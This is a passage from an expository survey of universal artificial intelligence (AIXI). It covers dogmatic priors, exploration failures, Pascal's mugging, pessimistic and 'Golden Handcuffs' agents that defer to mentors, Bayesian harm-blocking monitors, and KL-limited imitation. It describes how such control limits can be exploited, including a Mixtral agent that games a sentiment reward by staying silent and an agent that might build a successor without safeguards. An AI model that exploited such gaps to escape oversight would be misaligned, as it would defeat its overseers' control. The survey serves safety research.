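The general theorem has the same limitation. Leike shows that if the true environment μ has positive weight and the agent follows a policy π, the value the mixture assigns to π converges to π's value in μ with probability 1. The proof uses domination and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, as the proof for prediction does. The result covers only the policy the agent follows. Another policy may be far better, but if the agent underrates it, the agent may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

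### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage a universal prior can do through untested beliefs. Their construction starts with any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and a small number ε. It adds a hypothesis ν that gives the same probabilities as ξ while the agent obeys π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. The new prior mixes the two:

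ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

Like other weighted averages of a universal prior and a single hypothesis, ξ′ is itself a universal mixture.

While the agent obeys, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes. By Bayes' rule the posterior weight of ν is therefore

½ ξ(h) / [½ ξ(h) + (ε/2) ξ(h)] = 1/(1 + ε),

and it stays there for as long as the agent obeys. For ε = 0.1 it is 0.91. Suppose that obeying earns 0.2 per step on average.

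| Component | Posterior weight | Value of obeying | Value of departing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν, with the punishment | 0.91 | 0.2 | 0 |
| ξ, the ordinary mixture | 0.09 | 0.2 | at most 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.2 | at most 0.09 |

The agent would follow the prescribed policy even if the ordinary mixture assigned the maximum expected reward to departing from it. It departs only if it expects the policy to earn so little that it has almost nothing to lose. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior because the threat of punishment makes the agent conform to an arbitrary doctrine.

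The same prior would do little harm to a predictor. Whatever actions someone else chose, ξ′ would give each history at least 0.05 times the probability that ξ gives it, so switching from ξ to ξ′ would add at most 4.3 bits to the total log loss. A single departure followed by any reward above zero would refute ν. An acting agent never makes that observation, because ν makes the expected loss of reward from a departure too large. The invariance theorem, which limits the effect of the choice of machine on prediction, therefore has no counterpart for the rewards AIXI earns.

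Leike and Hutter apply the construction to simple tasks. If an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. If the agent chooses among slot machines with different average payouts, the prior can keep it on any machine that pays something. But an agent that cares only about its next reward learns to predict the sequence. It comes to expect almost no reward for following the policy at bits where the policy's answer is wrong, so the threatened penalty for deviating no longer deters it.

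### Indifference and the loss of optimality

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior leaves the agent with no preference between actions. It applies to an agent with a finite lifetime, say 20 trials with two possible actions at each. The machine that defines the prior first reads 20 bits, then an ordinary program. If the kth bit is 1, the machine swaps the two actions at trial k before passing them to the program. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the agent can't learn from the first eight trials whether the actions are swapped at the ninth. Both actions therefore always have the same expected consequences, and every policy is optimal. A program preceded by 20 zeros runs as it would on the ordinary machine, so the change adds only 20 bits to its length, but a longer lifetime needs a different machine that reads more bits.

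Leike adds a case in which the weights do not change. AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, searches for proofs that a program never overstates the value of its own policy, then follows whichever proved program reports the highest value. Leike alters the universal machine so that it searches for a contradiction in arithmetic while it runs, and outputs an impossibly high value if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the altered machine computes the same thing as the original. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the required proofs do not exist and AIXItl has no program to follow.

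Hutter proved that AIXI, like the mixture in prediction, is Pareto optimal whichever machine defines its prior. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that always does nothing. Suppose that a rival did at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. The environment needs to store only one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if π is not.

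The intelligence score depends on the machine too. An AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the lowest score possible on an ordinary measure. An unaltered AIXI also scores badly if the measure puts nearly all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Under a suitable universal prior, even doing nothing scores within ε of the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which weakens the hope that the choice of machine would matter little.

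These proofs show what can happen under some universal machine, but not what is typical. On a familiar machine, the punishing hypothesis ν needs extra bits to state the policy and the punishment. If that takes 50 bits, ν has roughly 10^−15 of the weight of ξ. A hypothesis that rewards the same departure may be about as long and offset ν. Leike and Hutter say that one should consider the machines in their proofs unnatural. Still, their results refute the argument that any universal prior will do, since universality alone allows all of these failures.

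### Why AIXI stops exploring

Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, whatever positive weights its prior gives them. An agent is asymptotically optimal in a class if, in every environment of that class, the value of its policy converges over time to the best value still available.

Leike's proof uses two environments, A and B. In A, the agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of 1/2 at every step, or enter a corridor where the reward is 0. The corridor is longer the later the agent enters it, and an agent that enters at step t keeps only a fraction 1/t of its remaining value.

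Suppose that AIXI, acting in A, entered the corridor infinitely often. AIXI learns the value of its own policy, so its expected value on entry would have to approach the true value, which tends to zero. But A is deterministic and consistent with every observation, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. Staying put has value 1/2 in A, and therefore at least w/2 in the mixture. Because AIXI maximises expected reward, it would not enter the corridor when the expected value of doing so is below w/2. AIXI must therefore stop entering the corridor after some step t₀.

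Environment B is the same as A until t₀, after which the corridor gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI has the same history in B as in A, so it stays where it is and receives 1/2 forever when it could receive 1. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because the agent settles for a strategy once it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains.

The dogmatic prior requires an unusual machine, but this argument works for any machine by choosing an environment to suit it. The argument does not show that the failure is common, since B changes exactly when the agent stops looking. It also does not show that AIXI's decision was unreasonable, because under its prior the search was not worthwhile.

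Legg and Hutter had reported that AIXI reaches optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. Leike traces much of the confusion on this point to a theorem in Hutter's book whose wording leaves unclear which policy generates the history. AIXI's choices become nearly optimal on a history produced by another policy that explores enough, but AIXI may not explore enough itself. The theorem does give a guarantee for AIXI's counterpart in a narrower class, where there are finitely many states, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent looks further ahead as it ages. Such an agent can always bear the loss from exploring again from scratch, and no hypothesis in its class contains an inescapable punishment.

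### Repairs and their costs

An asymptotically optimal agent must keep exploring forever. If it stopped, it could miss a door that was locked at every earlier attempt but opened the next day. It must also explore for long enough at a time to see delayed results. That length is its effective horizon, the number of future steps that contain nearly all of the discounted value.

BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, adds exploration to AIXI. At each decision it calculates how much information it could expect to gain about which hypothesis is true. If the amount exceeds a threshold, it spends a whole effective horizon maximising that gain. Otherwise it acts as AIXI would for one step. The threshold falls slowly to zero, so the agent keeps returning to exploration while there is something left to learn. If the effective horizon grows more slowly than time, the average shortfall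 from the best available value goes to zero.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes an agent explore by choosing hypotheses at random. The agent draws one hypothesis according to the posterior weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for an effective horizon, and draws again. In the button example, it would press the button with probability one half at the first draw. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, each draw has a 9% chance of picking an ordinary hypothesis instead of the punishing one, so the chance of picking an ordinary hypothesis at least once in 25 draws is about 91%.

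Leike proves that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling goes to zero in every environment of the class. The intuition is simplest for deterministic environments. If the agent draws a hypothesis that predicts too much reward, it follows the policy that is optimal under that hypothesis, receives less than predicted and discards the hypothesis. A hypothesis that predicts too little reward may survive while the agent follows its policy, but it loses its weight when the agent draws a better one and earns more than is possible under the first. The true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent keeps drawing better hypotheses. Leike notes that an optimistic agent, which acts on the most favourable hypothesis still consistent with its data, also succeeds, and credits Sunehag and Hutter with the proof.

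These agents can lose a lot of reward while they learn. Leike's example has 101 slot machines. The first pays 0.99 at every pull, one of the other hundred pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 pulls, an agent that maximises expected reward stays with the first machine and loses 1 unit compared with the best choice. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 50 units.

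Traps are worse, because the agent cannot recover from them. For example, in one environment going left first gives a reward of 1 forever and going right gives 0 forever, while in another the rewards are swapped. Any policy that picks one of these actions with certainty earns nothing in one of the environments. An asymptotically optimal agent has to investigate every apparent trap, since it might contain something valuable, and BayesExp must take exploratory actions even when it assigns a very high probability to disaster. Asymptotic optimality does not penalize the disaster, because once no action can earn any reward, all policies are equally good and the agent is optimal again. Designers of cautious agents therefore give up asymptotic optimality.

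The losses are bounded in environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible until step t, and then switches to the best policy, can expect nearly as much reward from then on as one that behaved well throughout, with the difference going to zero as t grows. In recoverable environments, and with suitable discounting, an asymptotically optimal agent's average loss per step compared with the best policy goes to zero. But recoverability is a property of the environment, so a universal prior cannot guarantee it. All of these guarantees also hold only in the limit, so they allow any behaviour in the first million steps.

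### Agents that face other learners

The convergence theorems assume that the prior gives the true environment positive weight. This assumption is harder to satisfy when the environment contains another agent of the same kind. AIXI's hypotheses are environments that an algorithm can approximate from below, but AIXI's own policy is not computable. If two AIXIs play a game, each is part of the other's environment, and neither prior is guaranteed to include the true environment.

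Game theorists call the missing condition a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who give positive prior probability to each other's actual strategies learn to predict each other. It is hard to find a rich class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs over that class. Enlarging the class tends to produce best responses that lie outside it, much as Putnam's diagonal argument uses a predictor to construct a sequence that the predictor fails to predict.

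Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano removed this obstacle in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with more than a given probability. If the true probability exactly equals the one in the question, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program might ask whether it will output 1 with probability above one half and then do the opposite. Any definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes or no with equal chances, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and a random answer is allowed. Programs with access to such an oracle can therefore reason about one another without an infinite regress, and the best response to beliefs about such programs is also such a program.

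Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, and so are agents built on them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) uses this result to prove that Bayesian players converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in known repeated games. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. A grain of truth makes the other players predictable, but it does not make a Bayesian agent explore enough when the rules of the game are unknown. The convergence proof for unknown games is for players that use Thompson sampling.

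### Agents inside their environments

AIXI treats its decisions as coming from outside the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who presses buttons and watches the screen but does not expect to be inside the game. A real agent, however, runs on hardware that its environment can alter.

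The most direct remedy is to apply the universal prior to the whole history, including actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Each hypothesis must predict the agent's actions as well as its observations, so a hypothesis that predicted the actions well gains weight as an account of the environment. Researchers had generally assumed without proof that this design fails. The obstacle is that the agent's actions come from a process outside its hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

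They find a failure in about the simplest environment, where the reward copies the action, which is either 0 or 1. For some sequence of actions, the joint mixture never learns this rule reliably. The probability it assigns to the correct reward repeatedly falls clearly below 1, and the probability of the whole series of rewards, given the actions, goes to zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture includes the copying rule as a hypothesis about rewards alone, so the probability it assigns to the series never falls below that rule's prior weight.

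The failure involves the missing probability of semimeasures. Rescaling the joint mixture so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to one lets it learn every deterministic environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. The unscaled forecasts must therefore fall short because they assign probability to the history ending, not to the wrong reward. It is unknown whether rescaling also helps in stochastic environments, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions itself. The theorem needs an incomputable sequence of these actions, which the agent's own policy might never produce.

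Wyeth and Hutter favour reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle. Its hypothesis class includes the process that produces its actions, so there is no reason to treat them as adversarial. It still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would evaluate a chance to improve its own program.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as the rest of the universe. Suppose its program takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing two copies takes little more than 1,000 bits, because the description can state the program once and refer back to it, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. An Occam prior therefore favours universes in which other agents resemble this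 one, so the agent's own choices become evidence about theirs.

This changes what the agent does in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so classical game theory recommends it. Now let p be the probability that the other player chooses the same as the agent, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is worth more if p exceeds 5/7, as it does against an exact copy, where p is 1.

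The calculation uses evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of an action, so it recommends defecting even against a copy, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's. The correlation between the players comes from the Occam prior, but the prior does not determine which theory is right.

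Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to obtain a grain of truth for these agents. They prove that the agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices correlate with those of others. An agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong, so convergence does not guarantee that similar agents will cooperate.

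## Decisions that hang on hypotheses of very low weight

A hypothesis with a posterior weight of one in a million can shift a forecast by at most one part in a million, but it can affect a decision far more, because an expected value multiplies each weight by the stakes. AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a hypothesis of that weight can change a policy's expected value by at most a millionth. If the stakes have no limit, a hypothesis of any positive weight can determine what the agent does.

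### Pascal's mugging

The best-known example is *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers: 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s in it. The number with four arrows is far larger, but a short program can compute it. Naming more victims therefore adds few bits to the description of the threat, so the hypothesis's weight, 2^−K for a description of K bits, falls much more slowly than the number of victims rises.

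A tower of 2s shows the effect at a smaller scale. Suppose stating the stranger's powers takes 100 bits and each 2 in the tower takes another 5 bits (lengths invented for easy arithmetic).

| 2s in the tower | Lives at stake | Length | Weight × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2^4 = 16 | 115 bits | 2^−111 |
| 4 | 2^16 = 65,536 | 120 bits | 2^−104 |
| 5 | 2^65,536 | 125 bits | 2^65,411 |

The first two threats are negligible. The third takes only five more bits to describe than the second, but its expected toll has more than 19,000 digits.

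*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers, as a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, whose wager on God's existence gave the problem its name. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will keep a promise. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, so Pascal expects to gain 100 days by giving up one, and he hands it over. He had earlier refused an offer of 20,000 livres because he thought the mugger was less likely to deliver a larger sum. An Occam prior gives some of the same protection, since most large numbers have long descriptions, but some, like the tower of five 2s, have short ones.

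The hypothesis that the stranger will kill 2^65,536 people unless paid has an opposite, that the stranger will kill them only if paid. Because the stakes are finite, the two cancel only if their weights match exactly. With so many lives on each side, even a tiny mismatch leaves an enormous difference in expected deaths, which determines the agent's decision. Yudkowsky thinks cancellation does answer Pascal's original wager, where rival gods all promise infinite rewards.

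### De Blanc's theorem

This problem arises even without a mugger. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that an agent with unbounded utility and a prior of this kind has no well-defined expected utility for any action it has not yet tried.

In the theorem, the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent knows its output for finitely many inputs and is considering a new input k. The theorem assumes, first, that the hypotheses include every computable function that fits the data; second, that each hypothesis's weight is at least some positive computable function of its position in a list of programs; and third, that the agent's utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as some unbounded computable function of the output. The universal prior meets the second assumption even though K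 is uncomputable, because the length of any particular program for a hypothesis gives a lower bound on its weight.

1. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs in the list gives on input k, ignoring programs that never stop. No computable function F can stay above B. If one did, a program could find its own position p in the list and output F(p), so B(p) would be at least F(p).
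2. For each program that stops on k, build a hypothesis that reproduces all the known data and gives, on new inputs, an output whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as that program's output on k.
3. The weights of these hypotheses shrink no faster than some computable function.
4. B overtakes every computable function infinitely often, so infinitely many of the hypotheses have a weight and a utility whose product is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

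If the agent has never refused before, refusing the mugger therefore has no defined expected utility either. More data does not help, because the construction works for any finite record. Bounded utilities always give a convergent sum, so a computable utility function has well-defined expectations under these priors if and only if it is bounded.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and assign a utility to the whole sequence of their perceptions. If that utility is unbounded above in a way a program can detect, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. De Blanc considers the assumption that utility depends on perceptions the most questionable one, and compares it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than about their families.

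### Replies and their costs

De Blanc suggests bounded utility as perhaps the simplest remedy. If utility counts lives only up to a trillion, the 125-bit threat is worth at most 10^12 × 2^−125, or about 2 × 10^−26 of a life. But the agent is then indifferent between saving a trillion lives and saving a thousand trillion, even when both outcomes are certain. If utility instead approaches its limit gradually, the agent is still nearly indifferent at that scale. Bostrom's Pascal considers 2,000 happy days twice as good as 1,000, and no bounded utility can preserve such a ratio at every scale. The bound must also be low enough, because with a limit of 2^200 lives, a 125-bit threat could still be worth 2^75 lives.

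One can instead change the prior, so that a claim to affect N people gets a probability of less than about 1/N. Yudkowsky's later essay *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) describes a drawback. Suppose a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10^(10^100), then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear in the sky. An agent that started with a probability below one in a googolplex should apparently still consider the offer bogus. It would need more than 10^100 bits of evidence to reach even odds, and the known universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The silhouette could provide that much evidence only if it were almost impossible unless the stranger is honest, but a hallucination would also explain it, and that hypothesis has a fairly short description.

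The penalty also makes beliefs depend on preferences, so two agents with the same data and the same description language could disagree about the facts because they value different things. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends penalties of this type as the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger. It concedes that they leave some long-shot gambles attractive and that strong evidence could overcome them. (This "dogmatic" solution is unrelated to the dogmatic prior that locks AIXI into a policy.)

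Yudkowsky also considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. This penalty would reduce the weight of a world containing 3↑↑↑↑3 people, but it would also favour a world in which the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because that world needs less computation.

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* develops another reply, which is to disregard chances below some threshold, though it acknowledges that the choice of threshold remains somewhat arbitrary. A threshold can also make an agent overlook a serious risk made up of many small ones. An agent that ignores chances below one in a million will ignore a one-in-two-million risk every time, even if it takes that risk a million times and the total chance of harm is about 39%.

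### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Some hypotheses in the universal prior stop giving forecasts after a certain point, like the 6-bit program that produces no output after ten trials of the lamp. A predictor can treat the missing probability as a technical matter, but an agent has to assign it a value. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare two ways of doing so in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

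On the first reading, the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies and keeps only the rewards received so far. On the second, it represents complete ignorance about what comes next, so the hypothesis stands for the set of all probability distributions that divide the missing probability among the possible continuations. A cautious agent evaluates each policy by its lowest expected utility over that set. For bounded utilities, this minimum equals the Choquet integral, a version of the expected value for probabilities that need not be additive.

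In one example, an agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^−t, so always choosing action 1 has value 1. If the ending is treated as death, with no reward afterward, always choosing action 2 has value 2/3. If the agent instead assumes the worst possible continuation, and every possible reward is 1 or 2, it still receives 1 at each step after the ending. Always choosing action 2 then has value 4/3, so the agent prefers it to always choosing action 1.

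If 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the worst continuation gives zero reward, so the two readings agree. Wyeth and Hutter thereby recover AIXI's usual value function as a special case. The readings differ again when rewards are negative. An agent that receives only negative rewards may seek death on the first reading, because death ends its losses, but on the second reading it expects the worst losses to continue.

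An algorithm can also approximate the worst-case value from below for a wide range of utility functions, which is not generally possible on the death reading when rewards can be negative. The proof that an optimal policy exists requires a continuous utility function, which roughly means that events matter less the further in the future they are. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, but they add that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

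### The pessimistic agent

Designers can use the influence of unlikely hypotheses to make an agent careful. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and selects from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. A larger β includes less likely hypotheses and makes the agent more cautious.

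An agent like this would rarely explore on its own, so it can let a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe, choose some of its actions. At each step the agent samples an environment and a model of the mentor, as in Thompson sampling. It defers to the mentor if its own worst-case value is zero, or if the mentor's value in that sample exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

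Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be an environment that behaves like μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. This resembles the punishing hypothesis in the dogmatic prior, but here it protects against unprecedented actions. The data cannot separate μ_E from μ before E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, c. While μ_E is among the hypotheses the agent considers, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The chance that it ever causes E for the first time on its own is at most

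(1 − β) / (c · w(μ)).

The factor w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ, and it appears because μ_E loses weight whenever μ does. Large losses are unlikely, since when μ generates the data, the chance that its weight ever falls to 1/m of its starting value is at most 1/m.

The theorem fails if the true environment μ has zero prior weight, and a very small weight makes it nearly useless. Suppose μ takes 1,000 bits to describe and the switch to zero reward adds 20 more. To keep the risk below 1%, the agent would have to consider hypotheses covering all but about 10^−309 of the posterior. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first, so that μ gains weight before the agent takes over. If its weight has reached one tenth by then, the agent can leave out about a billionth of the posterior.

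The proofs also assume that true rewards stay above some positive minimum, that the agent's set of mentor models includes the real mentor, and that a program can recognise E within the computing limits of the hypothesis class. Nobody has to write that program or know what E is. The performance results give no rates, and the agent is intractable for all but very simple hypothesis classes. If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2 and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β, so it doesn't simply copy its mentor.

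### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains similar caution from ordinary expected value. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new situation and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the best expected value falls to −1 or below. If L is one million, this happens when hypotheses that predict a reward of −L forever have a combined weight of only about two in a million.

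Such hypotheses gain influence at moments that are easy to describe. Any program that reads the history and stops at a particular moment gives rise to a hypothesis that predicts as before until then and −L from then on. If a short program can recognise E, a short program can also stop the first time E happens. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant, the reward-maximising part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. If K(E) + C is 20 bits, L has to be about a million. Larger values of L extend the protection to repetitions. With L at 2^30, their bound leaves the first 37 occurrences to the mentors.

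Unlike the pessimistic agent's guarantee, the protection against first occurrences does not depend on w(μ), the prior weight of the true environment, but how often the agent can act for itself does. The expected number of steps at which the agent calls in a mentor under the low-value rule is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)), where γ is the per-step discount factor. With L = 1,000,000, γ = 0.99 and a 1,000-bit environment, this bound is about 69 billion steps. If the prior excluded the true environment, the agent might leave every decision to its mentors.

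At step t, the agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3), for periods that slowly lengthen. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that its regret against the best mentor is of order T^(2/3 + ε) over T steps, for any small ε > 0. The share of steps at which it does noticeably worse than that mentor therefore goes to zero. The full bound contains a term proportional to L² · ln(1/w(μ)), so more safety weakens the performance guarantee. With one mentor and the numbers above, the bound on the average squared shortfall stays above 1, the largest shortfall possible, until about 10^46 steps. The agent may learn much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

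The guarantee in Golden Handcuffs applies to good novelty as well as bad. If a short program can recognise some superhuman level of performance and the mentors cannot reach it, the agent can't reach it either. The guarantee prevents a catastrophe only if the mentors never cause it. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks the handcuffs and that a mentor might be unable to stop. Like AIXI, the agent is uncomputable.

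### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a separate system that computes an upper bound on the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The average of the members' estimates may underestimate the danger, but the highest estimate is never below the correct member's.

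Using every theory would block nearly every action, so the predictor uses only plausible ones. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Suppose the true theory has prior weight w and α is less than δw. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δw, so the predictor always keeps it. The highest harm estimate among the kept theories is then at least the true probability of harm, at every step and for every action.

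If the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, the predictor can use a simpler rule. It multiplies each theory's posterior weight by that theory's estimate of the probability of harm, and uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. After enough data, this estimate is at least the true probability, but the proof does not specify how much data is enough. Both results require the true theory to have positive prior weight.

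Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated agent that chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 rounds. A reward above a threshold made the machine explode, which killed the agent and ended the game. There were 1,024 possible settings with equal prior weights, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the system rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the system rejected few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because however much data the agent collects, some simple theory may fit it and still predict harm from a harmless action.

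### Imitators of a trusted policy

Developers often try to keep a reward-maximising agent safe by training it to stay close to a model that imitates people. They limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's policy from the imitator, which measures how much evidence the agent's actions would give, on average, that the agent chose them rather than the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit can fail if the imitator is a Bayesian predictor with an Occam prior.

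Suppose a trusted person would never press a certain button, but the imitator has too little data to be sure and assigns a probability of one in a thousand to pressing it. An agent that presses the button with that same probability has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

The main theorem applies after an unprecedented event E. For every hypothesis about how the person behaves, there is another that agrees with it until E and then switches to a policy with nearly maximal reward. Describing the second hypothesis takes extra bits only for E, the agent's utility function, a number that fixes the target reward, and some fixed overhead. If these take a total of 40 bits, the altered hypotheses keep at least 2^−40 of the originals' weight, because they make the same predictions until E. The agent can therefore switch to that policy after E while diverging from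 the imitator by no more than about 40 bits over its whole lifetime, even if the person would never act that way.

More training data helps very little. It helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex, and that complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem shows that the limit permits the policy, but concluding that the policy is dangerous also requires assuming that nearly maximal reward requires harmful behaviour.

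Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, a language model that is not an explicit Bayesian imitator. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The limit on total divergence was 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, and silence added little more once it had become the pattern. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real teaching conversations would look like this. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the original model's above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that an agent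 can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator has not ruled out, but it does not show that high-reward policies are generally simple.

One proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, using the same kind of set as the harm predictor. It asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the person has prior weight w and α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the person. The imitator asks for help less often over time. But an agent that stays close to it must sometimes refuse to act, and no one has found a tractable way to approximate the imitator.

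## Rewards and preferences that the data do not settle

The steady and reversing lamp rules made the same predictions for twenty trials, until trial 21 distinguished them. Some hypotheses agree on the probability of every possible observation, so no amount of data can change the prior odds between them. This does not matter for an agent that only has to predict observations. But an agent may also need to know something unobservable on which the hypotheses disagree, such as what a person wants.

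Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still misses it. A method that assumed the student planned well might conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. To reach that conclusion, a method has to infer the student's biases as well as aims.

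### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a preference for short descriptions is enough to infer both. In their setting, a reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if

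p(R) = π.

They assume the method starts with the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. It can therefore predict every action, and more observation would add no information.

Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and knows both hands. She calls whenever she has the winning hand and folds whenever she has the losing one. The table gives three pairs compatible with this behavior, each with a reward of 0 for folding.

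| Pair | Planner | Reward for calling with the winning hand | Reward for calling with the losing hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the action with the higher reward | 1 | −1 |
| Reversed | Picks the action with the lower reward | −1 | 1 |
| Rule-following | Calls with the winning hand and folds with the losing one, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

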